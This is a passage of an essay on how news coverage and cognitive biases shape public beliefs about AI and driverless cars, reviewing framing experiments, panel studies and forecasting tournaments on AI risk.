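| News stories | 100 | 40 |

The driverless cars are twice as safe per mile. A reader who counts stories will find more about human drivers but can't tell from that count which is safer, because humans drove 100 times as far.

A more careful reader would compare the number of stories per mile driven, and would get a worse answer. There were 10 stories for every billion miles that humans drove and 400 for every billion driverless miles, so driverless cars appear to be 40 times as dangerous. But a driverless crash is 80 times as likely as an ordinary one to make the national news, so driverless cars crash half as often per mile. Readers can't tell from the stories that coverage differs this much. The same selection effect made bad events look more common than good ones in the invented newspaper.

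A reader who judges crash risk from news reports would be misled even with a perfect memory, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, could make the error worse. Reports of ordinary crashes are hard to tell apart in memory, while a report of a driverless crash often includes a company's name and a video. If the reader sees reports of 100 ordinary crashes and 40 driverless ones, but later remembers 5 of the ordinary crashes and 20 of the driverless ones, driverless cars will seem to crash more often, even without adjusting for miles driven.

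Real driverless cars also appear to be safer than human drivers, at least where they operate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The researchers worked for or with Waymo, so independent studies would be useful too.

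Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the 2023 death rate on American roads at 1.26 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would not prove that the cars save lives.

The real coverage rates are less certain. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, so a researcher could check what share of those crashes reached the national news. The researcher could do the same for human drivers with a sample of police reports.

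Public fear of self-driving cars has not closely followed their safety record. In early 2025, 61% of drivers surveyed by the American Automobile Association (AAA) said they were afraid to ride in one, and 13% said they would trust one.

AAA's earlier surveys suggest how a single case may affect public fear of self-driving cars. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Human drivers killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in the United States that year, but her death made news around the world. The share of American drivers who were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The timing suggests that the crash contributed to the rise, although a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs supervision, also died in a widely reported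 crash that March.

Fear did not rise after a later accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. In AAA's next survey, 66% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, compared with 68% a year earlier. Fear had risen sharply, from 55% to 68%, in the year before the accident. A notorious case can therefore coincide with a jump in fear, as in 2018, or with no increase.

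### How one case grows

The Cruise accident still had major consequences for the company, and the theory of social amplification of risk helps explain how. In the process Kasperson and colleagues describe, someone notices an event and passes on the details that seem important. Reporters, officials, campaigners and friends then select from these details, interpret them and pass them on again. People respond to the version that reaches them, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding new rules. Those responses have further effects, which become news and start the process again.

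The first reports on the Cruise accident covered the pedestrian's injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide, recalled 950 of them and lost its chief executive. Each step gave reporters a new reason to describe the accident. Just over a year after the accident, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

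Extensive coverage doesn't always exaggerate a risk. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the accident, and a company that hides what its cars have done is more dangerous than its crash record suggests. Some of the later coverage was about the false report, and readers were right to take it into account. They would have been wrong only to count each new article about the accident as another accident.

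In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief can spread through what they called an availability cascade. The more often people hear about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, so they mention it to others.

Suppose Anna sees a video of a driverless car hitting a cyclist and tells Ben that these cars are dangerous. Ben has no opinion of his own, so he believes her. Carla hears the same thing from both of them and thinks they reached this conclusion independently, though Ben only knows what Anna told him. David has read the crash statistics and disagrees, but he doesn't want to seem heartless about the cyclist, so he keeps quiet. Erik then hears warnings from three people and no objections. He is reasonably confident that the cars are dangerous, but all his evidence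 comes from one video.

Ben and Carla illustrate what Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade, in which people rely on the apparent beliefs of others because they know little themselves. David illustrates a reputational cascade, in which people hide their doubts to avoid disapproval. Campaigners and companies can start either kind deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case. (Sunstein has also made proposals for how regulators should respond.)

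The same process can spread a true belief or make people too calm. If Anna had enjoyed a smooth ride and recommended the cars, Ben and Carla might have repeated her recommendation, and an engineer who knew of a fault might have kept quiet to avoid looking like a crank. People in a cascade have less independent evidence than you would expect from how many of them agree, but they could still be right, so someone has to check the crash records to find out.

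A cascade can begin without an accident. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms warned that their experiments might create dangerous new ones. Rosenberg, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, wrote that people first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then speculation grew, and "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and some eventually attacked the scientists who had raised the alarm. When AI researchers warn about their own work, the public likewise learns about a danger from the people who know most about it, before there are any cases to count.

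### Harms that have never happened

A harm that has never happened is usually hard to imagine, so the availability heuristic can make people too calm about it. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an event with no real precedent by trying to imagine how it could come about. The event seems likely if they can think of a convincing story, and very unlikely or even impossible if they can't.

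In a 1962 study, the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as roughly the worst that could happen. They remembered many floods, but those memories misled them about larger ones. People who have seen chatbots invent a quotation or get a sum wrong could make the same mistake about AI. They have seen many failures, none of them catastrophic, and might take these as a guide to how badly AI can fail.

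An experiment with car mechanics suggests that expertise offers little protection. Slovic and colleagues describe how researchers gave students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. The full diagram had six main causes and an "other" category, to which the students assigned 7.8% of failures. Another group saw a diagram without three of the causes, including faults in the ignition. Those failures now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes.

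Lists of AI risks could have the same effect. If a newspaper describes job losses, deepfakes and biased hiring software but leaves out other risks, its readers may think that these three make up nearly all of the danger, and so may the experts it interviews. This can happen even if nobody plays down the other risks.

Films have given people vivid stories about AI disasters that have no precedent. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a film in which a malfunction started a nuclear war could make such a war seem more likely for a while. *The Terminator* might do the same for a machine uprising. But someone who finds killer robots from the future ridiculous might also dismiss other dangers, such as people gradually handing control of the economy to systems they can't correct. Fewer people can picture that danger because it is less suited to film.

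The heuristic therefore implies that people will give too much weight to AI harms they can easily recall or imagine and too little to the rest, not that they will overestimate AI's dangers in general. Their fears may also rise after a memorable event and fade as they forget it. Slovic and colleagues note that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall steadily as people forget it, although those who bought none before the earthquake needed it most.

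## Whether news coverage changes beliefs about AI

The argument's fourth premise is that the news has changed what people believe about AI. Vivid cases can distort estimates, but this premise still needs its own evidence. Communication researchers describe the possible effects as agenda-setting, framing and cultivation, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

In agenda-setting, the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how prominent it is in people's minds compared with other issues. If a newspaper writes about AI every day, its readers may start to rank AI above housing as a national problem, even if every article is neutral. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites earlier research finding that the media influenced which regulatory issues people considered important. To test for the same effect with AI, researchers would have to ask people how important AI is before and after a change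 in coverage, and check whether those who saw more of the coverage changed their answers more.

A framing effect occurs when people form different opinions of the same subject because the texts they read stress different aspects of it. The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different versions of a text, so that the groups differ only in what they read. Ideally, the versions contain the same facts, since otherwise a difference in opinion may come from the facts rather than the emphasis. Few of the experiments on AI meet this condition.

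Cultivation is the slow shaping of people's view of the world by years of similar portrayals, especially on television. Researchers cannot observe it in a short laboratory experiment. They need long-term records of what people watched and a way to separate the effect of watching from people's reasons for choosing those programmes.

Being concerned about an AI risk is different from judging how likely it is, and support for policies can change separately from both. An experiment that measures only one of the three provides little evidence about the others.

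Most research on attitudes to AI cannot show what caused those attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments.

### Experiments with hopeful and frightening messages

An early experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), found very small effects. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many problems (the "social progress" frame). A second group read a sentence saying that it brought dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

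Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. Pictures of menacing film robots had no clear effect by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the frightening sentence. Support was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence.

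Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers gave people a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. Participants then rated AI's likely impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life on seven-point scales. Compared with the control group, the article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits had no significant effect on that support.

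The comparison with the control group is weak because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its hasty members stayed in. Comparing the two groups that read articles avoids this problem, and those groups ended up 1.2 points apart. The article on risks had a greater effect, as we would expect from negativity bias, but it may also have been more persuasive, since nobody had checked that the two articles were equally strong.

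*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a discussion paper from the IZA labour institute, reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans on a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment. Some participants read that AI could save energy in buildings, others read that its electricity use rivalled that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for regulation from −100 to 100. The table gives the change in points relative to the control group, with an asterisk marking effects too small to distinguish from chance.

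| Outcome | After the positive message | After the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Support for regulating AI companies | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI heating and cooling systems | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6* | −9.3 |

The negative message, which was about electricity, also made people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, which it had not discussed. The hopeful message did not affect views beyond its own topic, but it was mainly about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. We therefore cannot tell whether the negative message had a wider effect because it was negative or because it was broader. The messages had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

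The negative text changed beliefs about AI's effects roughly four times as much as it changed support for regulation in the experiment with mock articles, and roughly five times as much in the one with energy messages. One reason may be that support was already high, averaging about 42 on the scale from −100 to 100 in the energy experiment's control group. Participants did not give probabilities in either experiment, so the results can't show whether the text made their forecasts better or worse.

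The readers of the energy messages had good reason to change their minds, because each group had learned different facts. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of framing. In August 2025, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other uncertainty and possible harm. The article's description of the chatbot also varied, presenting it as warm and human-like, precise and machine-like, or neither.

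The effect of the frame depended on whether a few words elsewhere in the article described the chatbot as human-like or machine-like. When the article described it as neither, readers of the progress version trusted it more, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The published coefficients imply that this difference nearly disappeared when the article described the chatbot as human-like (0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03 points) or machine-like (0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05 points).

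In a second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article had no clear direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. The hopeful version reduced fear a little, which accounted for a gain in trust of about 0.05 points. People's existing AI competence mattered far more. Each extra point on a competence index of attitudes, knowledge and use went with 0.76 points more trust in the first experiment and 0.48 in the second. Part of that link is unsurprising, since people who like AI in general tend to trust a particular chatbot.

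### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Many critics of news stories about AI causing human extinction say these stories distract from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this objection, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

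In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract ordinary readers from those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part in more than one.

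In each experiment, three groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about AI destroying humanity, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

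Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all of these questions.

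The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
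| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

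Six of the seven effects of extinction stories on views of immediate harm are positive, although only one of those is clearly different from zero. If the stories distracted readers from present harms, the effects should be negative. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the results, takes its title from the idea that one worry tends to go along with others.

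The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which had a p-value just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This fall did not recur in the third experiment. The unadjusted p-value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, though a much smaller one is possible.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two as about equal if they occurred, which is hard to take literally because one of them is human extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Fabrizio Gilardi said that people were "much more worried" about present risks, though the questions in the table were about likelihood and impact, not worry.

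This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people think present harms are less likely or less serious. Extinction stories could still distract from present harms by taking limited front-page space from other stories, such as one about biased hiring software. The control group in these experiments saw no headlines, so the extinction headlines displaced nothing. To test displacement, researchers would compare people who saw five extinction headlines with people who saw the mix of headlines they would otherwise have read.

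In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern. They argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public action. They work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they had reason to want an accurate answer, but also to promote a particular strategy. Their claim is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a story can fail to mobilise people without distracting them.

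Survey experiments cannot test the House of Lords' warning, because it concerned policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

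*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the claim into steps. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and another is that the extra investment keeps people from dealing with present harms. The first could be wrong because ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fears of extinction. The second could also be wrong, since companies with more money could spend some of it on present harms, if only to protect their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

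### Evidence from ordinary news use

People choose their own news outside experiments, so researchers follow the same people over time to see whose views change. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,205 participants from the March 2020 experiment again about six months later.

People who had followed technology news almost every day became about 0.3 points more favourable to AI on the five-point scale than those who rarely followed it. At the time, 55% of AI coverage contained the progress frame and 33% contained the Pandora's box frame. Brewer and colleagues interpret the result as support for the "loudness hypothesis" that people move towards whichever frame they encounter more often.

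If that is right, news can change opinion, but it was making people more positive. The hypothesis also weakens the argument about negative news, because most counts still find more positive than negative coverage of AI, and the amount of coverage alone would therefore predict growing enthusiasm. Negative stories could outweigh a larger number of positive ones, but then the number of stories would not be the deciding factor.

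People in the panel who read about technology every day probably like technology, and may have warmed to AI for reasons unrelated to the news. The researchers controlled for people's earlier attitudes to AI, their reliance on technology and their deference to scientists, but not directly for their enthusiasm about technology. They also asked about technology news in general, not articles about AI.

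When asked what first came to mind about AI, 13% of respondents mentioned something like the Pandora's box frame and 9% something like progress. In the news, progress was the more common of the two. Frequent readers of technology news were more likely to mention both, so news may give people hopes and fears at the same time.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, measured exposure to AI news more precisely. They surveyed Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750, and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and websites. For each person, they estimated exposure to a particular tone by multiplying three numbers for every outlet and adding up the results:

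days per week the person used it × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone of those articles

Suppose a man reads one newspaper every day and another twice a week. In the past month the first ran 10 articles with an average tone of −0.2, and the second ran 5 with an average of +0.4. His score is (7 × 10 × −0.2) + (2 × 5 × 0.4) = −10, so the researchers would expect his opinion of ChatGPT to fall.

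News exposure helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But the tone of the articles had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average opinion was 3.58 in the first of the four surveys and 3.59 in the last.

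The Dutch study is the best direct test of the fourth premise in everyday life, and it found that news raised awareness without changing opinion. It does not rule out a small effect on opinion, because the researchers knew which newspapers people usually read but not which articles, and this imprecision tends to hide real effects. The tone of Dutch coverage also hardly changed during those months, so the study cannot show how readers would respond if coverage became much more negative.

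Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. *Hype, hope or harm?*, a report by the media analysis company CARMA, compared 2025 coverage with a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. Middle East AI News reports that Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea had the most trusting and excited publics, and that their national media were similarly optimistic. But public and media attitudes differed even in Saudi Arabia, where excitement was 14 points higher among the public than in the media and trust was 10 points lower. Most countries had only 300 respondents, which gives a margin of error of almost six points.

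Even a perfect match between coverage and opinion would not show that the news had caused the opinions. As with causes of death, editors may print what their readers already want. Events can also affect both. A government that invests heavily in AI gives newspapers good news to report and engineers good jobs, so coverage and opinion would match even if the news had no effect on opinion.

Public feeling and media coverage also diverged over time. Sanchis reports that the share of people who named trust as their main feeling about AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in early 2026, while the share of media coverage expressing trust fell from 35% to 26%. Sanchis suggests that everyday use of AI may have reassured people, but acknowledges that the data cannot establish the cause.

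### Other reasons opinion may have soured

Most of the rise in American concern about AI since 2021 came in the first half of 2023 or shortly afterwards, although young adults have continued to grow more worried. Any explanation has to fit this timing and account for why opinion in the rest of the world has not soured in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of its yearly AI report, shows that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

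Personal use of chatbots fits the timing of the change in American views, since chatbots were new in early 2023, but frequent users tend to worry less. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) notes in an analysis of Pew's data that a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the use or the attitude came first.

Young Americans may have learned some of their worries about AI from using it rather than from the news. Sanchis cites a Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18% in a year, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. In the same survey, 56% said AI helped them work faster, and 80% thought that relying on it would make learning harder. A student could reach that second conclusion after letting a chatbot write an essay and remembering nothing about it.

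Fear for jobs is another plausible cause, and it has grown in Pew's surveys since 2024. In the CARMA survey, people under 20 chose job losses more often than any other serious risk. They will soon look for their first jobs, so they have more at stake than retirees. However, coverage of AI's effect on young people was also overwhelmingly negative and often concerned jobs. To separate the effect of news coverage from that of job risk, researchers could compare young people who read similar news but work in occupations that AI affects to different degrees.

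Distrust of AI companies may help explain why positive coverage does not reassure people. Sanchis found that chief executives were the most positive commentators on AI but among the least trusted, and that nearly six in ten people thought companies exaggerated their use of AI. Readers who distrust executives will get little reassurance from articles that quote them. Distrust could explain the rise in concern since 2021 only if it grew around the same time, and CARMA's surveys began too late to show whether it did.

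Statements by AI leaders fit the timing of the jump in concern better. In May 2023, scientists and company heads signed a statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Pew's next survey, that summer, recorded the jump. Most people could only have heard about the statement through the news or social media, so this explanation does not rule out a news effect. But if journalists accurately reported what AI leaders had said, the coverage might have raised concern without any newsroom bias, and responsibility would shift toward those leaders.

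There is less evidence that social media changes beliefs about AI. In the Dutch study, people who used Twitter more were more likely to learn about ChatGPT. But participants' use of Twitter, YouTube or TikTok had no clear link to how much they expected ChatGPT to affect society. The researchers did not record which posts people saw, so a few very popular ones could still have influenced these expectations.

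Films are unlikely to have caused a recent change in views of AI, since films like *The Terminator* (1984) have been around for decades. In the American panel, watching science fiction did not by itself predict a change in support for AI. But people who often watched it and often talked about technology became less favourable than the rest of the model would predict. Films may give people frightening images that affect their views more once a conversation or news story brings them to mind.

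### What a single message cannot show

The experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single message, so they cannot show how long the effects last or what happens when people see many such messages. Suppose one worrying story raises a reader's concern by 0.25 points and half of any increase fades each week. With one story a week, concern is 0.25 points higher after the first story, 0.375 after the second and 0.44 after the third. It then approaches a limit:

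0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 points.

A steady supply of bad news would therefore raise concern for a few weeks and then keep it at the higher level. This may answer the objection that constant bad news cannot explain why American concern stopped rising in 2023. Researchers could also check whether concern falls when the stories stop, as it should. In this example, only about 0.03 points of the increase would remain after four weeks. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect of news about AI actually fades.

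In real life, people can also skip a story. If an article lowers support for AI by an average of half a point when people have to read it, but only a fifth of the public would open it, the average effect on the public is a tenth of a point. The people who would open it may also react differently from those who would not. For example, they may already agree with the article, so it would change their views little.

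People also see opposing messages. When Bingaman and colleagues showed participants both the hopeful and the frightening sentence, support was close to what it was with neither. But most later experiments showed each participant only one side, so their effects are a poor guide to what happens when someone reads a worrying article and then a cheerful one later that day.

Participants may also guess what the researchers expect. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who read positive and negative articles about factory robots noticed the difference in tone, though they found the articles about equally interesting. Guessing is more likely when researchers ask the same questions before and after the reading, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), where one group read a packet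 of articles about large-scale dangers from AI. Researchers can then measure how each person's answers change, but participants can see which answers the researchers hope to influence.

A better study would follow people for months while they read news on an app. The app would randomly assign some of them to see more stories about AI's harms and others to see more about its benefits. Everyone could ignore any story, and the app would record which ones they opened. Every month, researchers would ask how concerned they were about AI, how likely they thought specific events were, and which policies they supported. The researchers would keep asking after the app returned to normal, to see which changes in opinion faded, and would repeat the study in countries with different levels of concern.

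Such a study would be expensive because the effects are probably small. As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). To detect an effect of 0.1, researchers need 16 ÷ 0.01 = 1,600 people per group. If only half of the participants open the extra stories, the average effect falls to 0.05 and each group needs 6,400 people.

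## Whether the public misjudges AI risks and benefits

The argument's fifth premise, that the public's beliefs about AI are inaccurate, is hard to test. Most polls do not ask for expectations precise enough to check, and for the worst harms there may be no reliable benchmark to compare those expectations with.

### How to score a belief

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Assessing calibration takes many forecasts, because one wet day doesn't show that 30% was too low.

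Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. Ruth forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Omar forecasts 60% on 50 of the days, 30 of which are wet, and 0% on the other 50, which are all dry. His forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they are far more informative.

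The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The average score over many forecasts is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for the worst possible one. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Ruth scores 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry one. Her average is 0.21, and Omar's is 0.12.

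Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "more concerned than excited", because the answer gives no probability and refers to no event. Polls about specific outcomes come closer, but they report shares of people, not probabilities. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 64% of American adults surveyed in 2024 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The poll could produce that same result whether the average probability was 51% or 64%. The average would be about 51% if those 64% thought the chance was 55% and everyone else thought it was 45%, and it would be 64% if everyone was certain one way or the other.

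### What to compare the public with

Observed frequencies, where they exist, are the best standard for judging people's beliefs about risk. Death statistics showed how inaccurate students' estimates for tornadoes and diabetes were, and crash records can be used to check beliefs about driverless cars. But nobody keeps a reliable count of most harms from AI, and last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's if the systems have changed. Frequencies are least useful for rare disasters. Even if a disaster had a 26% chance of happening each year, there would be a 5% chance of ten years without one (0.74 to the tenth power), so a decade without a disaster can't show that the risk is small.

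AI experts know more than most people about what AI systems can do, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on AI, and many of them will earn more if it succeeds. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts who were authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among those at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be reluctant to think badly of the companies that pay them. People who study AI's dangers for a living, by contrast, have a self-interested reason to think those dangers are large.

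The experts' overall view also depends on which experts respond. In the same survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

Forecasters with good records usually have no career in AI to protect. The best known are superforecasters, who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a large forecasting tournament funded by a U.S. intelligence agency or did very well on the forecasting website Good Judgment Open. But they earned these records mainly on geopolitical questions, and may be worse at predicting what a new technology will do by 2050.

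Experts and superforecasters have both made large errors about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants from the two groups. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are known so far. Four of those questions concerned AI's progress on tests, and the table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave to the actual outcome.

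| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% to all four questions would have scored better, at 0.25. Both groups were too optimistic about how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they didn't simply underestimate technology in general.

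Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is some evidence that the public forecasts badly, though most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

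We cannot use participants' accuracy on these questions to decide whose long-term fears to believe. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

### A serious AI accident by 2050

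The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that puts the same forecasting questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, though not everyone answers every survey.

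In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median answer was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public's figure was the lowest by a wide margin, whereas we would expect it to be the highest if news had given people an exaggerated fear of AI disasters.

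The public could still turn out to be right. These are the Brier scores for each median answer, with lower scores being better:

| Group | Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Experts | 62% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The order reverses depending on a single outcome, so that outcome cannot settle who is well calibrated. To see how little it would teach us, suppose we know that the true chance is either the public's 35% or the experts' 62%, and consider the two equally likely. If the event happens, the probability that the experts had the right figure rises from 50% to

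0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.35) = 64%.

If it doesn't happen, the probability that the public had the right figure rises to 63%. Either way, we would still have more than a one-in-three chance of choosing the wrong group in 2050, so researchers would need many such questions. If both groups gave these same answers to 100 questions, the experts would have the better average score when more than 48.5% of the events happened, which is the midpoint between the two answers.

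Some evidence should be available before 2050. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 31% chance by 2035 (half of 62%) and 16% by 2031.

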